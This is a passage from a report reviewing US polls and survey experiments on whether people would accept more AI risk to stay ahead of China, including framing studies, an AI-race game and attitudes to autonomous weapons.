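However, that question hardly set safety against national advantage. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter concerned only with defeating America's enemies could easily have chosen it. The survey also asked what the United States should do with its advantage. Half of voters wanted to use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing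 requirements. Only 23% wanted to build such a system as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Caution still led, but with much less support than in the first question, and about a quarter of voters chose neither policy.

Two polls that asked voters to compare dangers had much closer results, and in one of them more voters saw China taking the lead as the greater danger. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a survey of 2,000 registered voters that the pollster McLaughlin & Associates conducted with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The pollsters told respondents that slowing AI development in the United States could lead to China becoming the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk to the safety of the American people. China becoming the leader was chosen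 by 43%, and rapid American development by 36%. Republicans chose China by 47% to 35%, while Democrats chose rapid American development by 41% to 37%.

Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question in a March 2026 survey by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. 43% thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% thought it riskier to impose strict regulation that might let countries like China lead, and 23% were unsure. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap in either poll. Among Republicans, 48% considered limited regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats. That six-point difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but it gives no sign that Republicans were keener to race China.

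The table groups the questions by what people would give up for safety. Quotation marks show published wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Date and sample | Poll and source | Choice offered | What safety might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, US adults | Gallup and SCSP, in Vigers and Lall | Maintain "rules for AI safety and data security", or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | Speed | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
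| September 2026, US adults | Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Speed | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Fox News, in Balara | Protect public interests, or promote innovation | Innovation | 80% public interests, 19% innovation |
| March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Change Research, in Swartz | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive globally | Competitiveness | Majority for stricter rules, including among Republicans |
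| June 2024, 1,040 Americans | AI Policy Institute, in TIME | "Taking a careful controlled approach", or moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI | Being first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for the careful approach |
| June 2024, same survey | AI Policy Institute, in TIME | Use the American advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, or build it fast to outpace China | A decisive advantage over China | 50% stop, 23% build fast |
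| December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Fox News, in Balara | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | Staying ahead of China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Change Research, in Swartz | Stricter rules, even if the United States potentially cedes its AI lead to China | The lead, possibly | Majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for than against |
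| March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Napolitan News Service | "Which is a bigger risk": limited regulation, or strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | The lead, possibly | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules, 23% unsure |
| May 2024, 2,000 registered voters | America's New Majority Project | "Which is greater risk to the safety of the American people": rapid AI development at home, or China becoming the world leader | The lead, possibly | 36% rapid development, 43% China, 22% don't know |

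### Does support fall as the cost becomes plainer?

Americans seem less likely to choose safety when the alternative is staying ahead of China than when it is faster development. Among respondents who picked a side, about 90% chose safety in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls, where choosing it meant slower development. In questions about staying ahead of countries like China, that share was 80% in Fox's poll, 57% in Napolitan's and 46% in the America's New Majority Project poll.

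The questions also differ in how they describe the options. Fox offered voters a "careful approach", which few people would object to. Napolitan offered "strict government regulations", which someone who dislikes regulation could call the bigger risk without worrying about China. On the other side, "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" invites distrust of the companies, while "rapid development" may sound like progress. This could help explain why the voters Napolitan polled were more worried about AI at home than those polled by America's New Majority Project.

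The two polls are also nearly two years apart, and AI's reputation worsened during that time. In July 2025, 48% of Napolitan's respondents said programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28% said they were bad. By March 2026, 39% said they were good and 39% said they were bad.

A question about which danger is greater also differs from a question about what the government should do. Suppose that a voter considers a Chinese lead twice as bad as the accidents that rapid development might cause. Strict rules would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 percentage points and lower the chance of such accidents by 20 points. Taking the harm from the accidents as 1, the rules add

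0.05 × 2 = 0.10

of expected harm from China, and remove

0.20 × 1 = 0.20

of expected harm from accidents. This voter should support the rules, even though she would probably tell a pollster that China was the greater danger.

Some real voters seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. Earlier in the same interview, America's New Majority Project had asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. Voters chose limits over speed, 66% to 19%. The 43% who later called a Chinese lead the greater risk can include at most that 19%, so at least 24% of all voters gave that answer after choosing limits or expressing no opinion.

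The two Change Research surveys are more similar in wording, since both asked about stricter rules. Majorities supported such rules in both, so the possibility of losing the lead did not turn most voters against regulation. Without percentages, it is impossible to tell whether support fell, and any change could also reflect the year of AI news between the surveys.

Fox's two polls are more informative, particularly about age. In December, 80% of voters chose caution over staying ahead of China, and in May, 80% chose the public interest over innovation. But voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose caution in December, and less likely to choose the public interest in May (66% compared with 88%).

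A plausible explanation is that older Americans distrust the technology but are also more anxious to beat China. They choose protection over innovation, but more of them choose speed when the question is about staying ahead of a rival. The Pew results on the importance of leading fit this explanation. So does the poll by America's New Majority Project, in which baby boomers and older voters called China the greater risk by 49% to 31%, while Generation Z, the youngest group, called rapid American development the greater risk by 53% to 23%. The explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing different questions and the youngest groups are small. If it is right, mentioning China can change who supports caution even when total support stays the same.

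### Who asked, and how

Several sponsors wanted a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution and has since published *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll in which mandatory standards beat every alternative. America's New Majority Project leans the other way. Its summary includes advice on using the data, which notes that the threat of a Chinese lead can soften support for restrictions.

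Technology industry polls have tended to ask easier questions. Axios' *Americans see AI as competitive advantage* (2024) describes a poll for the trade group TechNet in which three in five adults expected AI to improve the country's ability to compete. This expectation is not evidence that they would give up safety for a competitive advantage. In the same poll, 62% supported companies and the government working together on "responsible AI development".

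Sponsors can choose a survey's wording, but so many different sponsors found a preference for rules or limits that bias in one direction can't explain it. SCSP promotes American competitiveness, yet its survey with Gallup found one of the largest majorities for keeping the rules. Fox News has a conservative audience and employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together. Even in the Gingrich-linked survey, voters preferred limits by more than three to one when they were asked about policy before China was mentioned. None of the direct policy choices in the table produced a plurality for speed.

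A second worry is that people choose safety because it is the respectable answer. Few people want to tell an interviewer that they oppose managing risks, and three-quarters of Fox's respondents in December spoke to one by telephone. But the voters who preferred limits by 66% to 19% answered online, without an interviewer. Wanting one's country to beat China is also a respectable answer, especially when the president often says the same.

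The wording probably makes more difference than embarrassment does. "Careful" and "safety" sound good, so attaching them to one side of a choice gives that side an advantage. When Napolitan replaced them with "strict government regulations", fewer than half of voters sided with regulation and almost a quarter were unsure. This is a good reason to doubt that the 80% figure measures support for any particular law. Vigers and Lall themselves say that the poll did not explore which rules people wanted to maintain. The agreement among pollsters is better evidence that most Americans lean toward caution than that four in five would still favor it after hearing a specific objection.

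There is little evidence on whether the Gallup result still holds. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, but it focuses on AI use, trust and training. Trust in AI was still low, and optimism about its effect on jobs and the economy had declined.

### What would losing the lead mean?

None of these questions described what would happen if China led. A respondent might imagine that the best chatbots would come from Beijing, or that the Chinese armed forces would be able to disable America's power grid. The second would be a far larger sacrifice for safety than the first. Because the pollsters all left out this information, the agreement among their results doesn't show how large a sacrifice respondents would accept.

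Poll respondents might change their answers more often when told about the military consequences of falling behind China than when told about the commercial ones, because most already expect foreign governments to use AI to attack the United States, as Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

Many Americans also doubt that the United States leads China in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them equal, and 33% weren't sure. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 22% said the country was falling behind, 12% said it was moving ahead, and the rest said it was keeping pace or didn't know. Two months before Pew's survey, Change Research had asked voters about ceding "America's lead" to China. Someone who thought China was already ahead could choose stricter rules without feeling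 that they were giving anything up, though someone else with the same belief might think America needed to hurry. People might be more reluctant to give up the lead if pollsters first told them that the United States was ahead.

Others reject the idea that China's behavior should determine American AI policy. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why America couldn't be "more humane about it" instead of building AI just because the Chinese were. Her objection is partly moral, so better evidence about China's progress might not change her mind, though it could sway someone who supports rules because he thinks America can adopt them and keep its lead.

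Most of the questions also don't offer the option of an agreement that would restrain both countries. Voters might like to avoid the choice through such an agreement, but they doubt it would work. In the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. In Fox's May 2026 poll, 51% of voters favored coordinating with other countries, while 49% preferred that the United States act independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans did not.

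Gallup found more support for cooperation when it named allies as the partners. Forty-two percent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with a smaller group of the closest ones, and only 14% wanted America to work alone. Many supporters of cooperation may be satisfied with a lead shared with allies, so they might not mind much if safety rules kept the United States itself from being first.

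## Does describing AI as a race change what people accept?

Isolating the effect of rivalry requires a survey experiment, because polls that mention a Chinese lead also differ in other ways from polls that don't. Few researchers have run such an experiment on this question. The largest shift in opinion, 14 percentage points, comes from a survey without a control group, while the best-known randomized experiment found that a call to stay ahead of China had almost no effect on opinion.

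### Three articles about an arms race

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for an Oxford research program now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of their January 2019 report, describes an experiment in the survey. Everyone read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of about 500 people read nothing more. The others each read one of three short articles, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full.

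The nationalist article argued for investing much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which an American security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and said China was on a path to "getting there first."

The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could cause catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. It ended by quoting Elon Musk, who thought national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

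The common-humanity article repeated that warning word for word but ended with the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but thought people could manage it for the good of the world.

Everyone then rated two statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages." Agreeing with the investment statement means accepting some extra danger for national advantage, although neither statement specifies how much.

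| Group | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist article | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War-risk article | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common-humanity article | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

People who read the nationalist article were no more supportive of military investment than the control group. Only the war-risk article had a statistically significant effect on agreement with either statement. GovAI reports that it decreased agreement with military investment "by 27%".

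That sounds like a fall of 27 percentage points, but the share of people who agreed fell by only about three. The 27% refers to an average score. The researchers gave 2 points for "strongly agree", 1 for "somewhat agree", 0 for neither, −1 for "somewhat disagree" and −2 for "strongly disagree". As GovAI's *Appendix A* explains, they gave people who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample. On this scale the control group averaged about 0.613 and the war-risk group about 0.446, so the relative fall was

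(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 = 0.27, or 27%.

The size of this percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.613 and 3.446, a fall of less than 5%. The share of respondents giving each answer is more informative. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18% and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%, which is a real but modest change for such a short text.

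The result may also be partly luck. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons with the control group, and even if no article had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant could be up to about one in four. The common-humanity article also raises doubt, because it contained the same warning about accidents but left support for military investment unchanged. Perhaps Musk's quotation made the difference, since he blamed the competition itself and Hawking did not, but the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from chance.

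### What the control group had already read

The result for the nationalist article is more relevant to American politics because politicians often make the same argument. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 6 percentage points. The article may therefore have raised support for military investment by as much as 4 or 5 points undetected, but a much larger rise is unlikely.

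However, everyone, including the control group, read the sentence about an AI arms race with China, and the investment statement also mentions falling behind China. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a nationalist argument for people who have just been told that a race is under way. It doesn't show how they would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race.

Some of the control group had probably read the war-risk warning too. In the questionnaire GovAI published, respondents had earlier rated five AI problems chosen at random from a list of thirteen. One of the thirteen was a US-China arms race, and its description included the same sentences about systems that nobody fully understands and accidents involving nuclear weapons. About 38% of each group would have seen it. If it affected them, the experiment understates the warning's effect on someone reading it for the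 first time.

The answers also suggest that Americans don't see racing and cooperating as opposites. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between agreement with the two statements, which is practically no relationship. Even among people who had read the war-risk article, it was only −0.12. If respondents saw the two as opposites, the correlation would be close to −1. Many may have wanted both a stronger military and a safety agreement. A rivalry frame can therefore raise support for competing without lowering support for safety.

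### The same question before and after China

America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift when it surveyed 2,000 registered voters on May 11–14, 2024. It first asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. After asking about the danger of a Chinese lead and trust in the Chinese Communist Party, it repeated the first question with "Now" in front of it.

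Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for the fastest development rose from 19% to 33%. The rest didn't know. Limits still led by 17 points, down from 47.

The 14-percentage-point shift is a net change, though the project describes it as 14% of Americans changing their opinion in favor of rapid development. The totals would be the same if 20% of voters had switched to favoring rapid development and 6% had switched away from it.

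No group of voters answered the question twice without hearing about China in between, so we can't tell how much of the shift the China questions caused. Some people may have changed their answer just because the word "Now" suggests that the new information should matter. Others may have given little thought to AI policy and formed an opinion only when asked again. If support for speed had risen from 19% to 24% in a hypothetical control group that answered unrelated questions in between, the effect of the China questions would be 9 points instead of 14. People may also stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would make the measured effect too small.

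The China questions also combined several messages. Voters heard that caution could give China the lead, and the next question raised doubts about whether China would keep an agreement. Someone who had favored limits in the hope that both countries would adopt them may have given up that hope without deciding that the lead is worth an added risk of catastrophe.

Still, the shift is unlikely to be only a reaction to hearing the question twice, because it differed so much by age. Support for the fastest development rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and older voters, from 16% to 36% in Generation X, and from 25% to 33% among millennials. In Generation Z it barely changed, from 34% to 35%. A simpler explanation than younger people being less eager to please pollsters, which may also be true, is that the argument about China worked best on older voters, who were also the most likely to call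 a Chinese lead the greater danger.

Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and by 12 points among both Democrats and independents.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race each other for money instead of surveying them about what a government should do. They recruited players online and analyzed the choices of 338, most of whom completed the game. Each played a company in a "technological race" against one other player.

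In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 and paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

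The danger was a "personal setback" that wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. Its probability was

maximum risk × (number of Unsafe choices / number of rounds),

and the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players who tied could also suffer a setback, but players who lost could not.

These rules create a strong temptation, which is easiest to see by working out a player's average earnings in a game of nine rounds.

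| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units each | 61 units each | 109 units for the Unsafe player |
| 60% | 59 units each | 27 units each | 103 units for the Unsafe player |
| 90% | 59 units each | 7 units each | 99 units for the Unsafe player |

In the most dangerous version, two players who always choose Unsafe do terribly. But a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk and is enough to beat a player who always chooses Safe. Each player therefore does best by being slightly less careful than the other, and if both keep trying to do this, they end up taking large risks.

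The researchers publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by which of six gambles each player chose, to predict their choices in the race, but players who took bigger gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

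Someone who chooses Unsafe 56% of the time and wins faces a setback risk of about 34% in the 60% version and 50% in the 90% version. Players were not noticeably more cautious in the more dangerous version, so they took on considerably more risk. Perhaps they cared more about winning than about the odds, or perhaps the £2 prize was too small for them to bother calculating the risk.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version. The lower risk may not explain this rate, because the researchers added this version later and with different players. South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the versions were no longer clear.

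### Does falling behind make people take risks?

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players whose own last choice was Safe, this raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the main statistical model). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

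A different, preregistered model allows some pairs to be more likely than others to choose Unsafe throughout the game. Its coefficient is smaller, at 0.282, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop suggests that part of the stronger result comes from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to the last move.

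The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the model leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappears and may reverse. In a simpler model that estimates one effect of race position for all situations, being ahead or behind made no clear difference.

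The idea is still plausible, because a player who is about to lose has little to protect. In the nine-round example, a Safe player who loses by half a step earns less than 9 units, and losers can't suffer a setback. Such a player gives up almost nothing by choosing Unsafe and might win 100 units. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people took greater risks in contests when their chance of winning was low, or when more of the reward went to the winner.

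But this reasoning works only if the loser escapes the danger, and a country that loses the AI race would not escape a global catastrophe. Desperation in an AI race makes sense only for someone who thinks living under the rival's power would be almost as bad as the catastrophe.

People may also take risks because they feel they have to match their opponent, even when they aren't behind. To explore this, the researchers simulated a population of players who used four simple strategies, and let the more successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. Two copiers who start with the same move, whether Safe or Unsafe, repeat it for the whole game. The simulation fit the real players' choices best when it included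 a lot of random behavior, so it shows how matching could sustain a race but not that these players reasoned that way.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people their country is falling behind changes public opinion. The nationalist article in GovAI's experiment had an explicit message about falling behind, because the official in the leaked memo expected China to win, but it didn't increase support for military AI. Perhaps the message was already familiar. In the same survey, 45% of Americans asked about China's AI research rated it above average, compared with 36% of those asked about their own country's. The voters who answered before and after hearing about China shifted toward favoring faster AI development, but they heard that caution could lose America the lead, not that America was already behind.

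The game also can't show whether describing AI as a race changes what the public accepts. Every player had an opponent, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful alone. The printed instructions mention companies and "technological supremacy", but not AI, China or any other country. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas people racing to build AI would also endanger everyone else. Accepting a 50% chance of losing £2 therefore doesn't show that a player is willing to risk other people's lives.

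### Reminders of rivalry outside the arms race

Researchers have tested articles about AI's benefits and dangers more often than rivalry frames. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomized experiment that used a true rivalry frame. Researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of competition with the United States in AI, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders, which concerned the separation of the two countries' technology industries, made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and college-educated people, so the researchers thought nationalism was the likely reason.

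Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that rivalry makes people accept a risk to themselves. But the risk was to their privacy, and each person could decide whether to take it. Someone who shares shopping records to help Chinese companies compete may still refuse to accept an added chance of mass death.

Nationalism could also make people more cautious about some AI systems. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign technology and support technology developed at home. A small American pilot study by Zhang and Zu, presented at a 2025 conference as *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, is consistent with the claim about foreign technology. They described an AI or electric-vehicle technology to 199 people, varied which country owned it, and asked whether the government should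 restrict or encourage its use. Advanced technology averaged 3.5 when it came from the respondents' own country and 2.6 when it came from a competitor, with higher scores meaning more encouragement.

The study had only about 33 people for each combination of owner and level of technology, so the exact figures mean little. It also had no question about whether Americans should take more risks with their own technology to stay ahead. But it suggests that responses to rivalry frames are hard to interpret. A person who reads that China is catching up might want weaker rules for American companies, a ban on Chinese chatbots, or both. A survey with questions only about "AI rules" would not distinguish between these views. People may also have different fears about a weapon that the rival already has.

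### How large are the effects, and what caused them?

The published figures cannot be compared directly. GovAI's "27%" is a relative change, while the "14%" from America's New Majority Project is in percentage points. The project's rise from 19% to 33% is a relative increase of 74%, much larger than GovAI's. The table puts the main results in percentage points. The figures for the race game apply to a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

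| Study | What the researchers compared | Difference in percentage points | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, nationalist article | Readers of the article and the control group | 2 fewer agree with more military AI, within the margin of error | Yes |
| GovAI, war-risk article | Readers of the article and the control group | 3 fewer agree and 6 more disagree with more military AI | Yes |
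| America's New Majority Project | The same voters before and after questions about China | 14 more for speed, 16 fewer for limits | No |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, matching | Choices after an opponent's Unsafe move and after a Safe one | 7 to 15 more Unsafe | No |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, falling behind | Players one step behind and players level, after both chose Safe | About 7 more Unsafe | No |

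The studies differ in the last column because only some used random assignment. GovAI's groups differed only by chance before they read the articles, as did the groups of Chinese internet users. The race game did not randomize opponents' moves, so an Unsafe choice might be a response to the opponent's last move, to something three rounds earlier, or to a habit both players had fallen into. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these results as causal. They could test the effect directly by pairing people with a computer that chooses Unsafe in randomly selected rounds.

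The 14-point shift is still useful evidence, although the design can't prove what caused it. The difference from GovAI's result may come from the questions, since a voter could easily want faster AI development in general without wanting more military AI. Six years also passed between the surveys, and GovAI's control group had already heard about the race. A single rivalry frame could plausibly reduce support for AI limits by anywhere from almost nothing to a little over ten points. Even after a 14-point shift, support for limits remained well above support for speed.

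Years of such messages may have a different effect. Each of these surveys measured opinion within minutes of people reading about the rival, and none measured it again a month later to see whether the change had lasted. In 2018 a politician's claim about an AI race with China was news to many Americans. Today the claim is familiar, so reading it again in a survey may barely change people's opinions, even if hearing it for years has changed them a lot.

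None of these studies gave people a probability of catastrophe to weigh. A new experiment could give one to everyone and show a message about China to only one of two randomly assigned groups. It would need about 1,600 people in each group, roughly three times as many as GovAI had, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

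## Do people accept riskier military AI once a rival has it?

Pollsters have asked Americans what their country should do if other countries build autonomous weapons first. These dangerous AI systems, also called "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human input once someone has launched them.

Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Vigers and Lall report that 39% supported American development of autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, and 48% opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose by 13 percentage points to 25%.

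This support is conditional, meaning it depends on what a rival country does. The undecided share hardly moved (13% and 15%), so on balance the new supporters came from the opponents. Nearly a third of Americans would oppose building the weapons even after other countries had built them.

Neither account specifies whether Gallup asked the same people both questions, but Axios writes that opinions "change", which suggests it did. If so, this was a before-and-after question without a control group, like the one from America's New Majority Project, and the new condition may explain only part of the 14-point rise. If Gallup gave each version to a random half of the sample, the new condition explains nearly all of the rise. Axios' headline names China, but both accounts describe a question about other countries in general, so respondents may have been thinking of Russia, or of no particular country.

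### Conscience or persuasion?

Political scientists were arguing about such shifts long before Gallup's survey. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against autonomous weapons. It cited the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war under which "the dictates of the public conscience" matter for weapons that no treaty yet covers. That made public opinion part of a legal argument, and in 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter set out to measure it.

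*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports that about 55% of American adults in Carpenter's survey opposed the weapons. Carpenter writes on the blog Duck of Minerva that most military personnel opposed them too, and that people who were unsure leaned toward caution. Her survey simply asked people how they felt and then invited them to explain why. Most supporters wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons, and some feared a dystopian future.

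Later polling outside the United States also found opposition. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that in December 2020, 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of such weapons and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that the opposition depended on the circumstances. In an experiment he published in 2016, he asked one group a version of Carpenter's question and found 48% opposed, 38% in favor and 15% unsure. Before answering, some other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and some that they were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, Horowitz explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*.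 In a talk covered by a student newspaper, The Colgate Maroon-News, in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

That claim is too strong. Carpenter points out that 50% of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective, compared with 48% in the group that read nothing. Support in that scenario can therefore have risen by at most about 12 points, from 38% to 50%, and only if nearly everyone who had been unsure became supportive. In his reply to her, Horowitz describes the increase as significant but gives no percentages.

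Carpenter mainly objected that the experiment did not measure conscience. Researchers can get almost any answer they want by asking leading questions, she argued, and Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favored the weapons. He had not asked anyone to imagine robots going out of control or slaughtering civilians. In her view, conscience holds people back when they have a practical reason to do something wrong, so giving people such a reason in an experiment measures how far they can be talked out of their initial moral position.

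Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said that most people know little about autonomous weapons and that politicians will frame the issue for them, so he wanted to test the effect of framing. He left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse, since Carpenter had already found opposition without using such scenarios. If even favorable scenarios had failed to raise support, he added, that would have been powerful evidence of public resistance. He also saw a weakness in Carpenter's method, since someone who dislikes all weapons will object to an autonomous one whether or not the autonomy bothers them.

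Horowitz's method is better for predicting what happens when leaders invoke a rival, because the public will hear that argument whether or not it is fair. But Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios also applies to Gallup's result. Gallup's respondents considered that other nations might build the weapons first, without considering how often the weapons might fail.

### Building, using and banning

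A more recent experiment, *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), supports the view that news about other countries changes opinion. Among 2,500 Americans, learning that rivals or allies were already developing autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to a taboo weapon. The result for allies makes this harder to accept as the whole explanation, since few Americans can feel threatened by an ally's drones. Perhaps some people find a weapon less shocking once respectable countries are building it.

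People may also come to support a weapon once a rival has it without becoming more tolerant of risk. Suppose the chance that autonomous weapons accidentally start a war is 4% if one country has them and 5% if two do. An American who would accept at most 2 percentage points of added risk should oppose building them first, which adds 4 points, but could support building them after a rival has, which adds only 1.

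Building second could also add more risk than building first. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka mention the fear that machines making decisions at high speed leave armed forces with less control, which makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely. If two such arsenals reacting to each other raised the chance of war from 4% to 12%, building second would add 8 percentage points, and this American should oppose it even more firmly than building first. Gallup's respondents had to guess which of these situations they were in.

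Many people who support research on AI weapons do not support deploying them. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to penalize Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of its AI. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. When the question mentioned enemies who might use the weapons, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them for defense, even if it chose not to deploy them.

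The 71% is close to the combined 70% who had favored research with or without deployment, so mentioning enemies seems to have changed little. Many people may see an enemy's weapon as a reason to understand the technology and keep it in reserve. Gallup's word "developing" covers both that position and support for deployment.

In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 73% of 2,200 adults supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered military system can use lethal force. About one in eight opposed it. However, none of the group's questions mentioned a rival. Support might be lower among people told that Chinese drones fire faster because nobody has to approve the shot.

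Many Americans would apparently prefer that nobody had lethal autonomous weapons. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty that would ban developing these weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was down from 81% a year earlier. Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty almost equally.

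If this poll and Gallup's describe the same public, at least 27% of Americans both want a ban on autonomous weapons and would want the US to build them if other countries did so first. These views are consistent for someone who would most like no country to have the weapons and would least like only a rival to have them. DiGiuseppe and his colleagues found the same combination in their experiment, where competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

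### What happens when people know the error rate?

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a test close to the one Carpenter had found missing. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with one of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one drone, and a computer program chooses it for the other. Neither drone puts UN troops in danger, but both may mistake civilians for insurgents. The participants said which drone the commander should use.

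One group read nothing more. The others also read data from earlier operations on the risk of misidentifying civilians, and the figures differed between groups.

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the human-piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the human-piloted drone | about 66% |

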